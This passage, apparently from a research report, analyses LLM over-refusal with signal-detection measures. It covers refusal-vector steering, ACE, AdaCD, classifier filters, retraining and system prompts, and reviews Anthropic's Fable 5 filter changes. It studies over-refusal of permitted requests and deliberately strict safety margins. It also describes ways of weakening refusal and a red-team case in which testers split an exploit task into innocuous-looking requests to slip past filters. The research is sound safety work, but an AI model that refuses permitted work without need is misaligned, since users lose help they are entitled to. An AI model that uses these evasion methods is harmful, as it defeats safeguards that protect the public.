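If λ is 1, w' is at right angles to r, so removing w' does not change the component along r. With this version, Llama 2 7B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests and still answered 65.6% of the harmless ones that sound risky, up from 14.8%.

The researchers used 128 requests of each kind to calculate candidate vectors at different layers and tokens, then chose among them by their effect on a refusal score. This score is the log odds that the response's first token is one that typically opens a refusal. They discarded candidates that greatly changed the model's first-token probabilities.

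The table shows results for five models with λ set to 1. False refusals are measured on risky-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | False refusals | Harmful requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 39.1% → 25.8% | 3.2% → 2.3% | 52.9% → 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7% → 52.4% | 3.1% → 6.1% | 66.9% → 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.2% → 34.4% | 1.6% → 5.4% | 47.6% → 47.2% |
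| Llama 2 13B | 94.5% → 73.3% | 1.6% → 2.3% | 53.6% → 53.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3% → 69.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% | 63.8% → 63.4% |

For Llama 2 7B, d' rose from about 1.1 to 2.0 and c from about −1.6 to −0.6. The model became less ready to refuse and better at telling these two sets apart. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, but with only 128 such requests, that is a change from 2 answers to 7, so the size of the improvement in d' is uncertain.

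The benefit was smaller on other kinds of prompt. The vectors and the false-refusal test in the table both came from OR-Bench. On OKTest, a separate set of harmless questions, false refusals fell by 5 or 6 percentage points for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, and changed by no more than 1 point for the other three models. A helpline would probably need to build its vector from its own callers' questions.

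Lowering λ gradually reduces refusal, because w' then keeps more of its overlap with the true refusal vector. Wang and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. With λ at 1, the model refused. At 0.8 it began to help but warned that the procedure could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave plain instructions.

Lower values generally increased compliance with harmful requests too, as a lower refusal tendency would. Wang and colleagues recommend values between 0.8 and 1 for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The value could go lower for Llama 2 13B, perhaps because its original threshold was so strict that most of the requests near it were harmless.

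However, the procedure selects the most effective candidate again for each value of λ, so changing λ may also change the layer the candidate comes from. In Llama 3 8B, the best candidates were mostly at layer 24 once λ reached 0.6, while the best true refusal vectors were at layer 13.

### A fixed reference point

Removing a vector sets the hidden state's component along it to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that zero has no special meaning for this component. It may be far from zero in all of a model's hidden states for requests it answers, in which case removing the vector produces hidden states that don't normally occur in the model.

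Their method, affine concept editing (ACE), replaces zero with a measured reference point. Let m₀ be the average hidden state for examples without refusal, m₁ the average for examples with refusal, and r = m₁ − m₀. ACE changes a hidden state x to

x' = x − proj(x) + proj(m₀) + αr

where proj(x) is the part of x that lies along r. The formula removes that part, puts in the average value for answered requests, and then adds a chosen amount of refusal. It follows from two requirements: the steered states should on average match the answered examples along r when α is 0, and the refused examples when α is 1.

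Suppose that, along r, answered requests average 10 and refused requests average 14. The operations would have these effects on two requests that start at 11 and 13:

| Operation | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11 | 13 |
| Add half of r | 13 | 15 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 |
| ACE with α = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ACE with α = 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| ACE with α = 1 | 14 | 14 |

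Addition preserves the gap between harmful and harmless requests, so it resembles a change of threshold. ACE removes that gap by discarding each prompt's original position, which is also why its strength has the same meaning for every prompt. If ACE worked perfectly, a model would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often at any setting, giving a d' of 0. ACE by itself can therefore turn refusal on or off but can't adjust a threshold. A deployer could pair it with a condition like the one in CAST to select which requests to change.

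Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open models, using a larger model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. On Llama 3 8B, α largely determined whether the model refused, whatever the prompt, while plain addition left a clear difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless prompts. ACE's control over refusal was imperfect at α values of 0 and 1, and the rates for the two kinds of prompt converged only at about −0.5 and 1.5. The researchers plotted refusal rates as curves and did not test general ability on standard benchmarks.

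They did find a clear difference in text quality. On Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which processes text recurrently instead of using attention, removing the refusal direction produced strings of stray numbers and letters, while ACE produced coherent sentences. The researchers chose the layer by inspecting outputs. Layers near the middle worked best, and a poor choice either had no effect or led to nonsense.

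### Adding and subtracting refusal at the next token

A method can use the model's own tendency to refuse without changing its hidden states. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed that when a model refuses a harmless request, words that would begin a helpful answer are still among its candidates for the first token. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Qwen3-8B gave "I", which led to a refusal, a probability of 61%, and "Kill", which could begin an explanation of the game, 0.9%.

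Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), runs the model on the request twice, once normally and once with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" At each position, it subtracts the first run's raw token scores from the second's and converts the result into probabilities, D. This refusal-token distribution favours tokens that the extreme prompt made more likely. The software then scores each possible next token as

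P(token with the extreme prompt) + αD

or

P(token with the extreme prompt) − αD

It adds D if the normal run agrees with the refusing run and subtracts D otherwise. The runs agree if they have the same top token and the normal run is at least 90% as confident in it as the refusing run. The idea is that a model will tend to refuse a harmful request with or without encouragement, but will be less certain about refusing a harmless one. In the Call of Duty example, subtracting D raised the probability of "Kill" to 90%, and the model explained how to play.

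Qi and colleagues set α to 4.5 and applied the method only to the first ten tokens, after which the model continued normally. They compared it with Wang and colleagues' vector removal on the same prompts. The table gives average refusal rates over three sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless, unmodified | Harmless, vector removal | Harmless, AdaCD | Harmful, unmodified | Harmful, vector removal | Harmful, AdaCD |
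|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 21.8% | 16.6% | 99.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% | 34.9% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% | 10.8% | 7.9% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

AdaCD did better than vector removal on both errors in all three models. Switching between adding and subtracting D was important for keeping both errors low. When Qi and colleagues always subtracted D, average false refusals fell from 19.2% to 14.8%, but the models answered 2.5% of harmful requests instead of 0.5%. When they always added it, false refusals rose to 48.0%.

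The method appeared to have little effect on answer quality or speed. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to general questions at 4.49 out of 5 on average with the method and 4.43 without it, and the time per token rose by 2% to 5%. The ratings cover qualities such as clarity and helpfulness but do not directly measure knowledge or reasoning.

The unmodified models already refused more than 99% of the harmful prompts, so the test doesn't show how AdaCD would handle disguised harmful requests that a model is uncertain about. Because AdaCD treats uncertainty as a sign that a request is harmless, it would push the model towards answering them.

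### Two anchor tokens

In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi also look for evidence in how the model responds to possible openings to a reply. They pair each request with the reply "Sure" and then with "Sorry". For each pair, they calculate the gradient, which describes how every weight would have to change to make that reply more likely. They never apply the change to the model, so its weights stay fixed.

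The method compares these gradients with averages from a few known unsafe prompts, using only the groups of weights that best separate safe from unsafe examples. This gives a similarity score for each anchor token, and software flags the request when

score("Sure") > t₁ and score("Sorry") > t₂

When the detector flags a request, the software begins the reply with words such as "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there. This guarantees how the reply starts, whatever method the software uses to choose later tokens. The model answers or refuses all other requests as usual. Setting up the detector took 10 safe and 10 unsafe example prompts.

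An earlier method, GradSafe, used only the "Sure" anchor. Chiniya and colleagues compared the two on XSTest and on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, averaging over Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 2 7B. They give false positives as a share of all prompts, but their precision and recall figures imply the following rates for harmless prompts:

| Test set | Anchors | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | d' | c |
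|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | "Sure" only | 5.0% | 12.8% | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| XSTest | "Sure" and "Sorry" | 9.0% | 6.0% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| ToxicChat | "Sure" only | 33.6% | 1.7% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| ToxicChat | "Sure" and "Sorry" | 27.3% | 2.7% | 2.5 | 0.7 |

On XSTest, the second anchor halved the false alarms, but the detector missed nearly twice as many harmful prompts. On ToxicChat, the detector missed fewer harmful prompts but raised more false alarms. In both cases d' hardly changed, so the second anchor seems mainly to have moved the threshold. On AdvBench, which contains only harmful prompts, the share missed fell from 0.8% to 0.2%.

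These rates apparently describe only the detector, not the finished replies. With ordinary decoding, the models complied with only 3.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts, fewer than the detector missed. An unflagged request goes to the unmodified model, which may still refuse it. Gradient-Controlled Decoding can therefore add refusals but can't remove the model's own, so it shares the main weakness of an external filter even though it uses the model's internal workings. It delayed the first token by roughly 13 to 18 milliseconds. Chiniya and colleagues did not measure general ability, but requests that the detector passes should get the same answers as before.

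### Whether strength works like a threshold

Steering strength acts purely as a threshold if changing it makes refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise and fall together and leaves the text otherwise the same. Wang and colleagues' λ roughly meets this condition within a limited range, but AdaCD's α does not. Qi and colleagues raised α from 3.5 to 5 on Llama 3 8B and found that false refusals fell steadily, while refusals of harmful requests first rose and then fell. They suggest that very strong adjustment pushed the model towards neutral replies that neither refused nor fully answered.

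In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break hidden states down into thousands of component directions called features. They added the direction of each of several hundred refusal-related features at increasing strengths, up to 20, and recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points.

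The strength needed to reach the target varied by feature, layer and model, and some features did not reach it. A strength of 3 may be more than enough for one feature and have little effect through another. In the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, 88 of 100 features reached the target at layer 20, most of them at strengths of 2, 3 or 5, and 73 did at layer 22. In the 9-billion-weight version, 73 of 75 features reached it at layer 20, but only 54 of 100 at layer 36. All 300 features in Llama 3.1 8B reached it, with a median strength of 5. The keyword test missed many refusals, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

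The output often became incoherent within the same range of strengths. At layer 20, Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the outputs because they were very short, repeated one token many times, or were too improbable to be fluent. At layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, incoherent text was so common that they excluded the layer from their main analysis.

To guard against the same problem, AdaCD normally excludes any token whose probability is less than 1% of the top token's. Without this limit, Llama 3 8B often produced fragments, such as "Airort delays K" in reply to a question about killing time at an airport. The measured false refusal rate rose from 16.6% to 57.9%, but Qi and colleagues consider that figure unreliable because so much of the text was garbled. A deployer who watched only the refusal rate could think the model had become stricter when its output was broken.

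In CAST, the cutoff θ and the steering strength are separate settings. Changing θ affects which requests CAST steers but not how strongly it steers them, so a deployer could fix the strength at a level that keeps the text fluent and use only θ as the refusal threshold. Lee and colleagues showed that moving θ widens or narrows the set of affected prompts, but did not explore this further.

### Side effects

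Adding a refusal vector can reduce a model's general ability even when the text remains fluent. Wang and colleagues tested addition on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and found that stronger settings made the models safer but lowered their scores on knowledge and reasoning tests. Removal probably does less damage because it changes a hidden state only as much as the vector is already present in it, while addition changes hidden states by the same amount on every request.

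Making the steering conditional might limit this drawback, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared their method, vector removal, with SCAN, which uses a classifier to decide whether to steer a request towards refusal or away from it. On Llama 2 7B, SCAN answered 91.8% of the safe XSTest prompts and vector removal answered 85.2%, but SCAN also complied with 6.5% of the unsafe prompts, while vector removal complied with none. Accuracy on MMLU was 40.5% with SCAN and 47.2% with vector removal. Wang and colleagues took SCAN's figures from its own paper, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap.

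Steering meant for another purpose can also move the refusal threshold. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors meant to change traits such as openness in six models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. Many of the vectors changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. In the five larger models, the size and direction of the change depended closely on how much a vector overlapped with the refusal direction. The researchers also tried two of the vectors on harmless prompts and found the same pattern, with one raising false refusals and the other lowering them.

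Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector before using it. This reduced the average effect on harmful compliance by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may partly restore the removed component. A deployer who steers a model for tone or personality would therefore need to measure both kinds of refusal error again, even after removing the overlap.

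## The case that moving a threshold is not enough

A cutoff treats any two requests with the same score the same way. If one is harmful and the other isn't, the system gets one of them wrong wherever the cutoff is set. When the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, only a change that moves those scores apart can reduce both false refusals and false compliances.

Sceptics can accept that a badly placed threshold is worth moving. In the earlier example, moving it from 2.33 to 1 halved the weighted error total, to the equivalent of about 31,400 false refusals, but no other threshold would reduce it further. Raising d' from 2 to 3 and resetting the threshold would cut the total to about 13,200.

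Harmful and harmless requests overlap partly because the same request can serve either purpose. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires scientists to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could send identical questions, and no classifier that reads only the text could tell them apart. Better training can reduce only the rest of the overlap, which comes from mixing up requests that a careful reader could distinguish, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

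### Overlap inside the model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, tested whether harmless prompts that models tend to refuse resemble malicious ones in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 100 malicious prompts, 100 ordinary harmless prompts, and 100 of these often-refused harmless prompts from OR-Bench. At every layer, they trained probes on the last token's hidden state to separate the malicious prompts from the ordinary ones. The probes did this accurately, but they classified the OR-Bench prompts much as they did the malicious ones.

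The researchers also converted Llama's hidden states at each layer into the words they made most likely. Malicious prompts gave words such as "sorry", and ordinary prompts gave words such as "sure". The falsely refused prompts gave a mixture of both, which suggests that these prompts lie near the boundary rather than deep among the malicious ones.

This is weaker evidence of overlap than it appears. The probes' training data contained no harmless prompts that sound risky. A probe could have separated the two training groups by detecting dangerous subject matter, and it would then have misclassified the OR-Bench prompts even if the hidden states contained enough information to tell them apart. Chang and colleagues tested their probes on prompts that included some from OR-Bench, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions,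 but for Llama's final layer those dimensions captured only 47% of the variation, so groups that overlap in the plot may be separate in the other dimensions.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that the overlap between harmful and falsely refused prompts varied by layer. In plots for Llama 2 7B, the two looked distinct at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. They judged this by eye, without measuring the separation. If the pattern is real, the model's final decision may blur a distinction it had made earlier, and a probe at layer 13 might recover it without retraining the model.

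Chen and colleagues also asked why a model trained on correctly labelled examples would still refuse harmless requests. For a harmless prompt that sounds risky, they define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

A small training step on harmful examples changes this preference by approximately

η × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful

Here η is the step size, g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients from training the model to refuse the harmless prompt and to answer it, and g_harmful is the combined gradient from training it to refuse harmful prompts. If g_harmful aligns more closely with g_refuse than with g_answer, training the model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one.

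Chen and colleagues observed this imbalance in Llama 2 7B. The gradients from harmful examples were similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions, so their effects could add up. The researchers' training method, GOAL, removes those directions from the gradients for harmless prompts that sound risky. It also trains the model to keep harmful and falsely refused prompts apart in its final layer. In relative terms, GOAL beat the next-best methods by up to 14.03% on false refusal and 1.20% on safety.

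### Retraining can trade errors too

Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee better discrimination. Zhang and colleagues compared their own training method with several others intended to make models resist jailbreaks. The table includes three of these:

- DPO trains a model to prefer some replies over others.
- NPO trains it away from harmful replies.
- RB changes its hidden states for safe and unsafe examples.

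The attack figures are averages over several kinds of jailbreak, and the refusal figures are averages over three sets of harmless prompts. The d' and c values are calculated from these averages, and the calculation counts every failed attack as a refusal, so the values are rough.

| Model | Added training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 13.7% | 40.3% | 1.3 | −0.4 |
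| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 5.2% | 55.9% | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | RB | 5.5% | 76.0% | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 2.6% | 89.8% | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Zhang and colleagues' method | 8.6% | 25.4% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 46.1% | 13.5% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Zhang and colleagues' method | 12.2% | 21.0% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 18.1% | 15.1% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Zhang and colleagues' method | 17.1% | 14.8% | 2.0 | 0.0 |

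On Llama, DPO had roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold. RB and NPO did worse, since d' fell as the model began to refuse more readily. Only Zhang and colleagues' method clearly reduced both successful attacks and false refusals. On Mistral, that method prevented many more attacks but also raised false refusals, and on Qwen it changed little.

Their method gives less weight in training to malicious examples that resemble falsely refused prompts. It also trains the model on refusals that come after a harmful reply has begun, so that the decision can draw on more context. The training used 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which was also one of the three false-refusal tests, and this may have improved the result on that test. Llama's false refusals also fell from 44.4% to 24.8% on FalseReject, a separate collection, but rose slightly on the third test, PHTest, from 11.3% to 12.3%.

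### Training filters from written rules

Developers can also retrain a filter and leave the model alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the predecessor of Constitutional Classifiers++. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules permitted explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generated examples of both kinds of content, and the researchers varied them by translating, rephrasing and adding jailbreaks. They trained the system's request and reply classifiers on these examples. The reply classifier scores a reply as the model writes it, and the system stops the reply if the score passes a threshold.

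An early version of Sharma and colleagues' classifier system resisted more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers but refused too much for general use. They then trained improved classifiers with a new constitution. In automated tests, the new system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

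A filter with a low average false-refusal rate can still wrongly refuse many questions on a single subject. On two sets of chemistry questions, the false-positive rates were 1.50% and 26.05%. A chemistry teacher might therefore find a filter unusable even though most customers never notice it. Sharma and colleagues consider it essential to list permitted content as well as restricted content, because examples of both help a classifier learn the boundary between them.

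### The changes to Claude Fable 5's filters

Anthropic faced this problem on a larger scale with Claude Fable 5. It launched the model on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, in addition to the filter that caught almost all biology queries. Together, the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some users triggered them constantly. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, had seen Fable refuse even to read a blog post if it related to security.

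Many of these false alarms were deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company later added that it can adjust the margin's size, so the margin effectively works as a refusal threshold.

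Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This first retraining also made false refusals more common, because the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

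Anthropic changed the biology filter in August. Over several weeks, it rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. Biology fallbacks fell by 85% in the company's own tests. The change mostly helped people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Professional biologists gained much less because Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

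Anthropic changed its cybersecurity filters on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new filters produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. They still could not ask it to write exploits, which are programs that use those vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* described the interventions as a major complaint among developers. The founder of a company that routes requests between models said they were part of why its users wanted to rely less on Claude.

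### A moved cutoff, a better filter or a new policy

Users see fewer refusals whether a developer raises the threshold, improves the filter or permits something it used to forbid, but the effects on safety can be very different. The filter in the worked example has a d' of 2 and a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to about 1.68 would cut false refusals by 85%, from 30.9% of harmless requests to 4.6%, but the share of harmful requests refused would fall from 93.3% to about 62%. A better filter, with a d' of about 3.2, could make the same cut in false refusals and still refuse 93.3% of harmful requests.

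Changing the policy changes which requests count as harmful, so the measured error rate can change even if the filter stays the same. Suppose an old filter blocks 500 ordinary coding requests and 300 requests to find vulnerabilities. If a new policy permits both, all 800 count as false positives. A new filter that allows every vulnerability request but still blocks 320 of the coding requests has 60% fewer false positives. For the coding requests, which the old policy also permitted, the reduction is only 36%.

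The August update changed the filter's weights, and Anthropic attributed the improvement to finer distinctions between harmless requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. It did not credit any of the gain to a moved cutoff alone. A diagram in the announcement shows the boundary shifting to allow more requests, but Anthropic presents this shift as a result of the better classifier. The company checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests but gave no detection rates. Without those rates, outsiders can't calculate how much d' improved or rule out that a higher cutoff contributed.

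The 85% figure also has two meanings. In August it referred to all biology fallbacks, and in September Anthropic applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Similarly, Anthropic first gives the 60% figure as a reduction in false positives and later as the average reduction in interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

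Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives more detail on the September change. The new policy allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still forbids looking for them in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code. The policy change therefore explains part of the reduction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

However, Fable 5.1's filters also blocked significantly fewer purely defensive tasks, such as writing secure code and fixing known flaws. Anthropic's July guidelines had already classed these tasks as harmless, so the new permission can't directly explain the drop. The filters still caught essentially every example in Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests, and they resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's had. These results suggest that the filters improved but don't prove it, because a test on which the filters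 score close to 100% can't reveal a small loss on harder requests.

Outside testing also found overlap between harmful and permitted work that better judgement of single requests could not remove. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits, and never obtained a working one from it alone. In ten sessions, they hid the overall aim by splitting the task into requests that were each defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced an exploit with help from a weaker model. Fable's filters blocked requests that stated the aim, but each separate part was permitted work when taken alone.

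### Why a better filter still needs a threshold

Supporters of threshold adjustment can reply that retraining takes time that operators may not have. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch, but users still waited about two months for the improved biology filter. The company says perfecting the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A strict boundary let it release the model for other uses in the meantime.

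Retraining a small open model is less demanding. Zhang and colleagues used at most 180 training steps, each on 16 examples. But anyone who retrains a model has to test it again for both errors.

An operator still has to choose a threshold after retraining improves a filter's discrimination. In the cost example, if d' rises from 2 to 3 because harmful requests score higher, the operator should raise the threshold from 1 to 1.5. If it stays at 1, the filter's errors are as bad as about 18,000 false refusals, instead of 13,200. Much of the benefit of retraining would remain, but the filter would refuse 15.9% of harmless requests instead of 6.7%.

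A single threshold would not suit every customer either. Zhang and colleagues combine the two error rates into one score, and recommend giving safety 70% to 90% of the weight in healthcare and children's products, and 30% to 50% in coding and creative tools. Even these categories are broad, since a poisons helpline counts as healthcare but can do serious harm by refusing to answer.

When a researcher and an attacker send the same words, further training on those words can't help. The operator has to risk refusing the researcher, risk helping the attacker, or find out more about who is asking. Anthropic takes the last approach with its verification programmes, which give vetted biologists and security professionals access to models with looser safeguards, in effect applying a different threshold to the same request.

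## Whether instructions improve the model's judgement or only its readiness to refuse

A system prompt is the easiest way to change how often a model refuses. An operator who can't retrain a model or access its hidden states can still tell it to avoid helping with unsafe requests. The operator probably hopes this will make the model judge requests more carefully, but the model may simply refuse more requests of every kind, as the sceptical view predicts. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested this by giving 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts and calculating d' and c.

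### Seventy-two system prompts

The prompts came from eight families, each with its own priority:

- **Answer:** answer safe requests directly.
- **Refuse:** decline unsafe requests.
- **Clarify:** ask a question when the user's intent is unclear.
- **Evidence:** answer only when there is enough information to do so.
- **Safe Help:** offer a safe alternative when full compliance would be unsafe.
- **Hierarchy:** put the system prompt's instructions above the user's.
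- **Source Isolation:** treat quoted or retrieved text as information, not as instructions.
- **Transform:** classify or summarise harmful text without acting on it.

Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. One vague Refuse prompt was "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." Explicit prompts named the kinds of request to decline, such as those seeking illegal or abusive actions. The clearest prompts also gave a fallback for uncertain cases, such as asking the user one question.

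For the refusal analysis, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten open models 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. To limit costs, they gave three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. They pooled the three wordings and calculated one d' and one c for each of the 312 combinations of model, family and clarity.

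### What the prompts changed

All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts, where c averaged 0.302, than under Answer prompts, where it averaged 0.553. At those values of c, a model with a d' of 2.4, close to the average, would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones under Refuse prompts, and 74% and 4.0% under Answer prompts.

Clearer prompts also increased refusal. Average c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback. Average d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, and differences this small could be due to chance.

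The clearer prompts may have increased refusals partly by mentioning refusal more often, and clarity itself may not have been the cause. The vague Answer prompts never mention refusing, but two of the three Answer prompts with a fallback tell the model to refuse in some cases. The Clarify prompts differ in the same way.

Gupta and Tanwisuth compared the size of these effects using partial eta squared, which divides the variation one factor explains by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. A value of 0 means the factor made no difference, and a value near 1 means its effect is much larger than the unexplained variation. The table gives the values for prompt family and clarity in the main analysis and in two checks on narrower sets of data.

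| Data | Family, effect on d' | Family, effect on c | Clarity, effect on d' | Clarity, effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| Ten open models, 850 requests | 0.063 | 0.360 | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.013 | 0.098 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, with values of 0.914 for d' and 0.942 for c. Among the ten open models, average d' ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. The largest gap between prompt families that Gupta and Tanwisuth report is about 0.2. An operator who wants better judgement would therefore gain more by changing the model than by rewriting the prompt.

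### Where sensitivity did move

Prompt family had a statistically significant effect on d'. Answer prompts averaged 2.46, compared with 2.25 for Evidence prompts and 2.28 for Clarify prompts. If the families were equally good, gaps this large would arise by chance about 0.3% and 2% of the time, respectively, after correcting for the number of pairs compared. Most other pairs showed no significant difference, and the direction of the differences varied between models. A particular prompt might therefore improve a particular model's judgement, even though no family did so reliably.

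The scoring may explain some of the exceptions. Both Clarify and Evidence prompts encourage the model to ask questions, but Gupta and Tanwisuth don't count questions as refusals. Answering a harmful request with a question lowers the model's hit rate, and so its d', even if the model detected signs of harm. Across all requests, Clarify prompts raised the share of replies that asked for clarification from 32.3% to 47.4%.

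Unequal spreads could explain some of the rest. In the earlier example, where harmful scores were twice as spread out as harmless ones, raising c by 0.25 would also raise d' by about 0.17. Answer prompts had the highest c, so this effect could explain part of their advantage in d'. Cacioli found that spreads were more unequal in two instruction-trained models than in a base model. This is a concern because the models in refusal tests are also instruction-trained.

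### How reliable the measurements are

The small samples for the proprietary models are a weak point. The 28 requests that all 13 models received include only 8 harmful ones, which gives 24 responses per condition after pooling the three wordings. If a model refuses 23 of these instead of all 24, its d' falls by 0.5 and its c rises by 0.25, which is as large as the average gap in c between Refuse and Answer prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded empty responses that the provider had blocked, so their figures don't cover everything a customer would experience as a refusal. The main result doesn't depend on these models, though, since it was stronger in the ten open models alone.

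The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that was shown only the replies. A human rater chose the same label, out of six, for 72 of 105 replies (68.6%). Most disagreements were over the 27 replies that the rater labelled safe help, only 5 of which the judge labelled the same way. But d' and c depend only on whether a reply is a refusal, and the published breakdown implies that the rater and judge agreed on that for 87% to 90% of the replies. All 105 replies came from the proprietary models, so the check provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on the other ten models.

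If the judge makes the same random errors under every prompt, d' will be too low throughout, but the comparison between prompts will still be fair. Errors that depend on the style of the reply are more serious, because the prompts change that style. For example, a reply that declines to give a lethal dose but offers a crisis line's number should count as safe help, but the judge might label it a refusal. A Safe Help prompt would make such replies more common.

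The definition of refusal can greatly change how accurately a model appears to predict its own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted its behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0% of the time. When only full refusals counted, the figures were 56.8% and 79.7%, putting Llama ahead.

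The conclusion is also limited because the prompts were short, general instructions, with no labelled examples and no detailed policy like the constitutions behind Anthropic's filters. A poisons helpline could write a prompt describing its callers and the questions they normally ask. This would give the model new information, and might improve its judgement in a way that a general instruction to be careful does not.

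### Why a refusal rate misranks models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design and showed that ranking models by refusal rate alone can be badly misleading. The prompts come in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the kind of task stays the same and the biological target changes. In one set, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin, which the researchers label benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively.

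The main measure is Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use prompts minus the rate for benign ones. J is 0 when a model refuses both equally often and 1 when it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones. The table gives results for six models, with d' and c calculated from the published rates using the usual correction.

| Model | All refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | d' | c |
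|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 3.3 | −1.2 |
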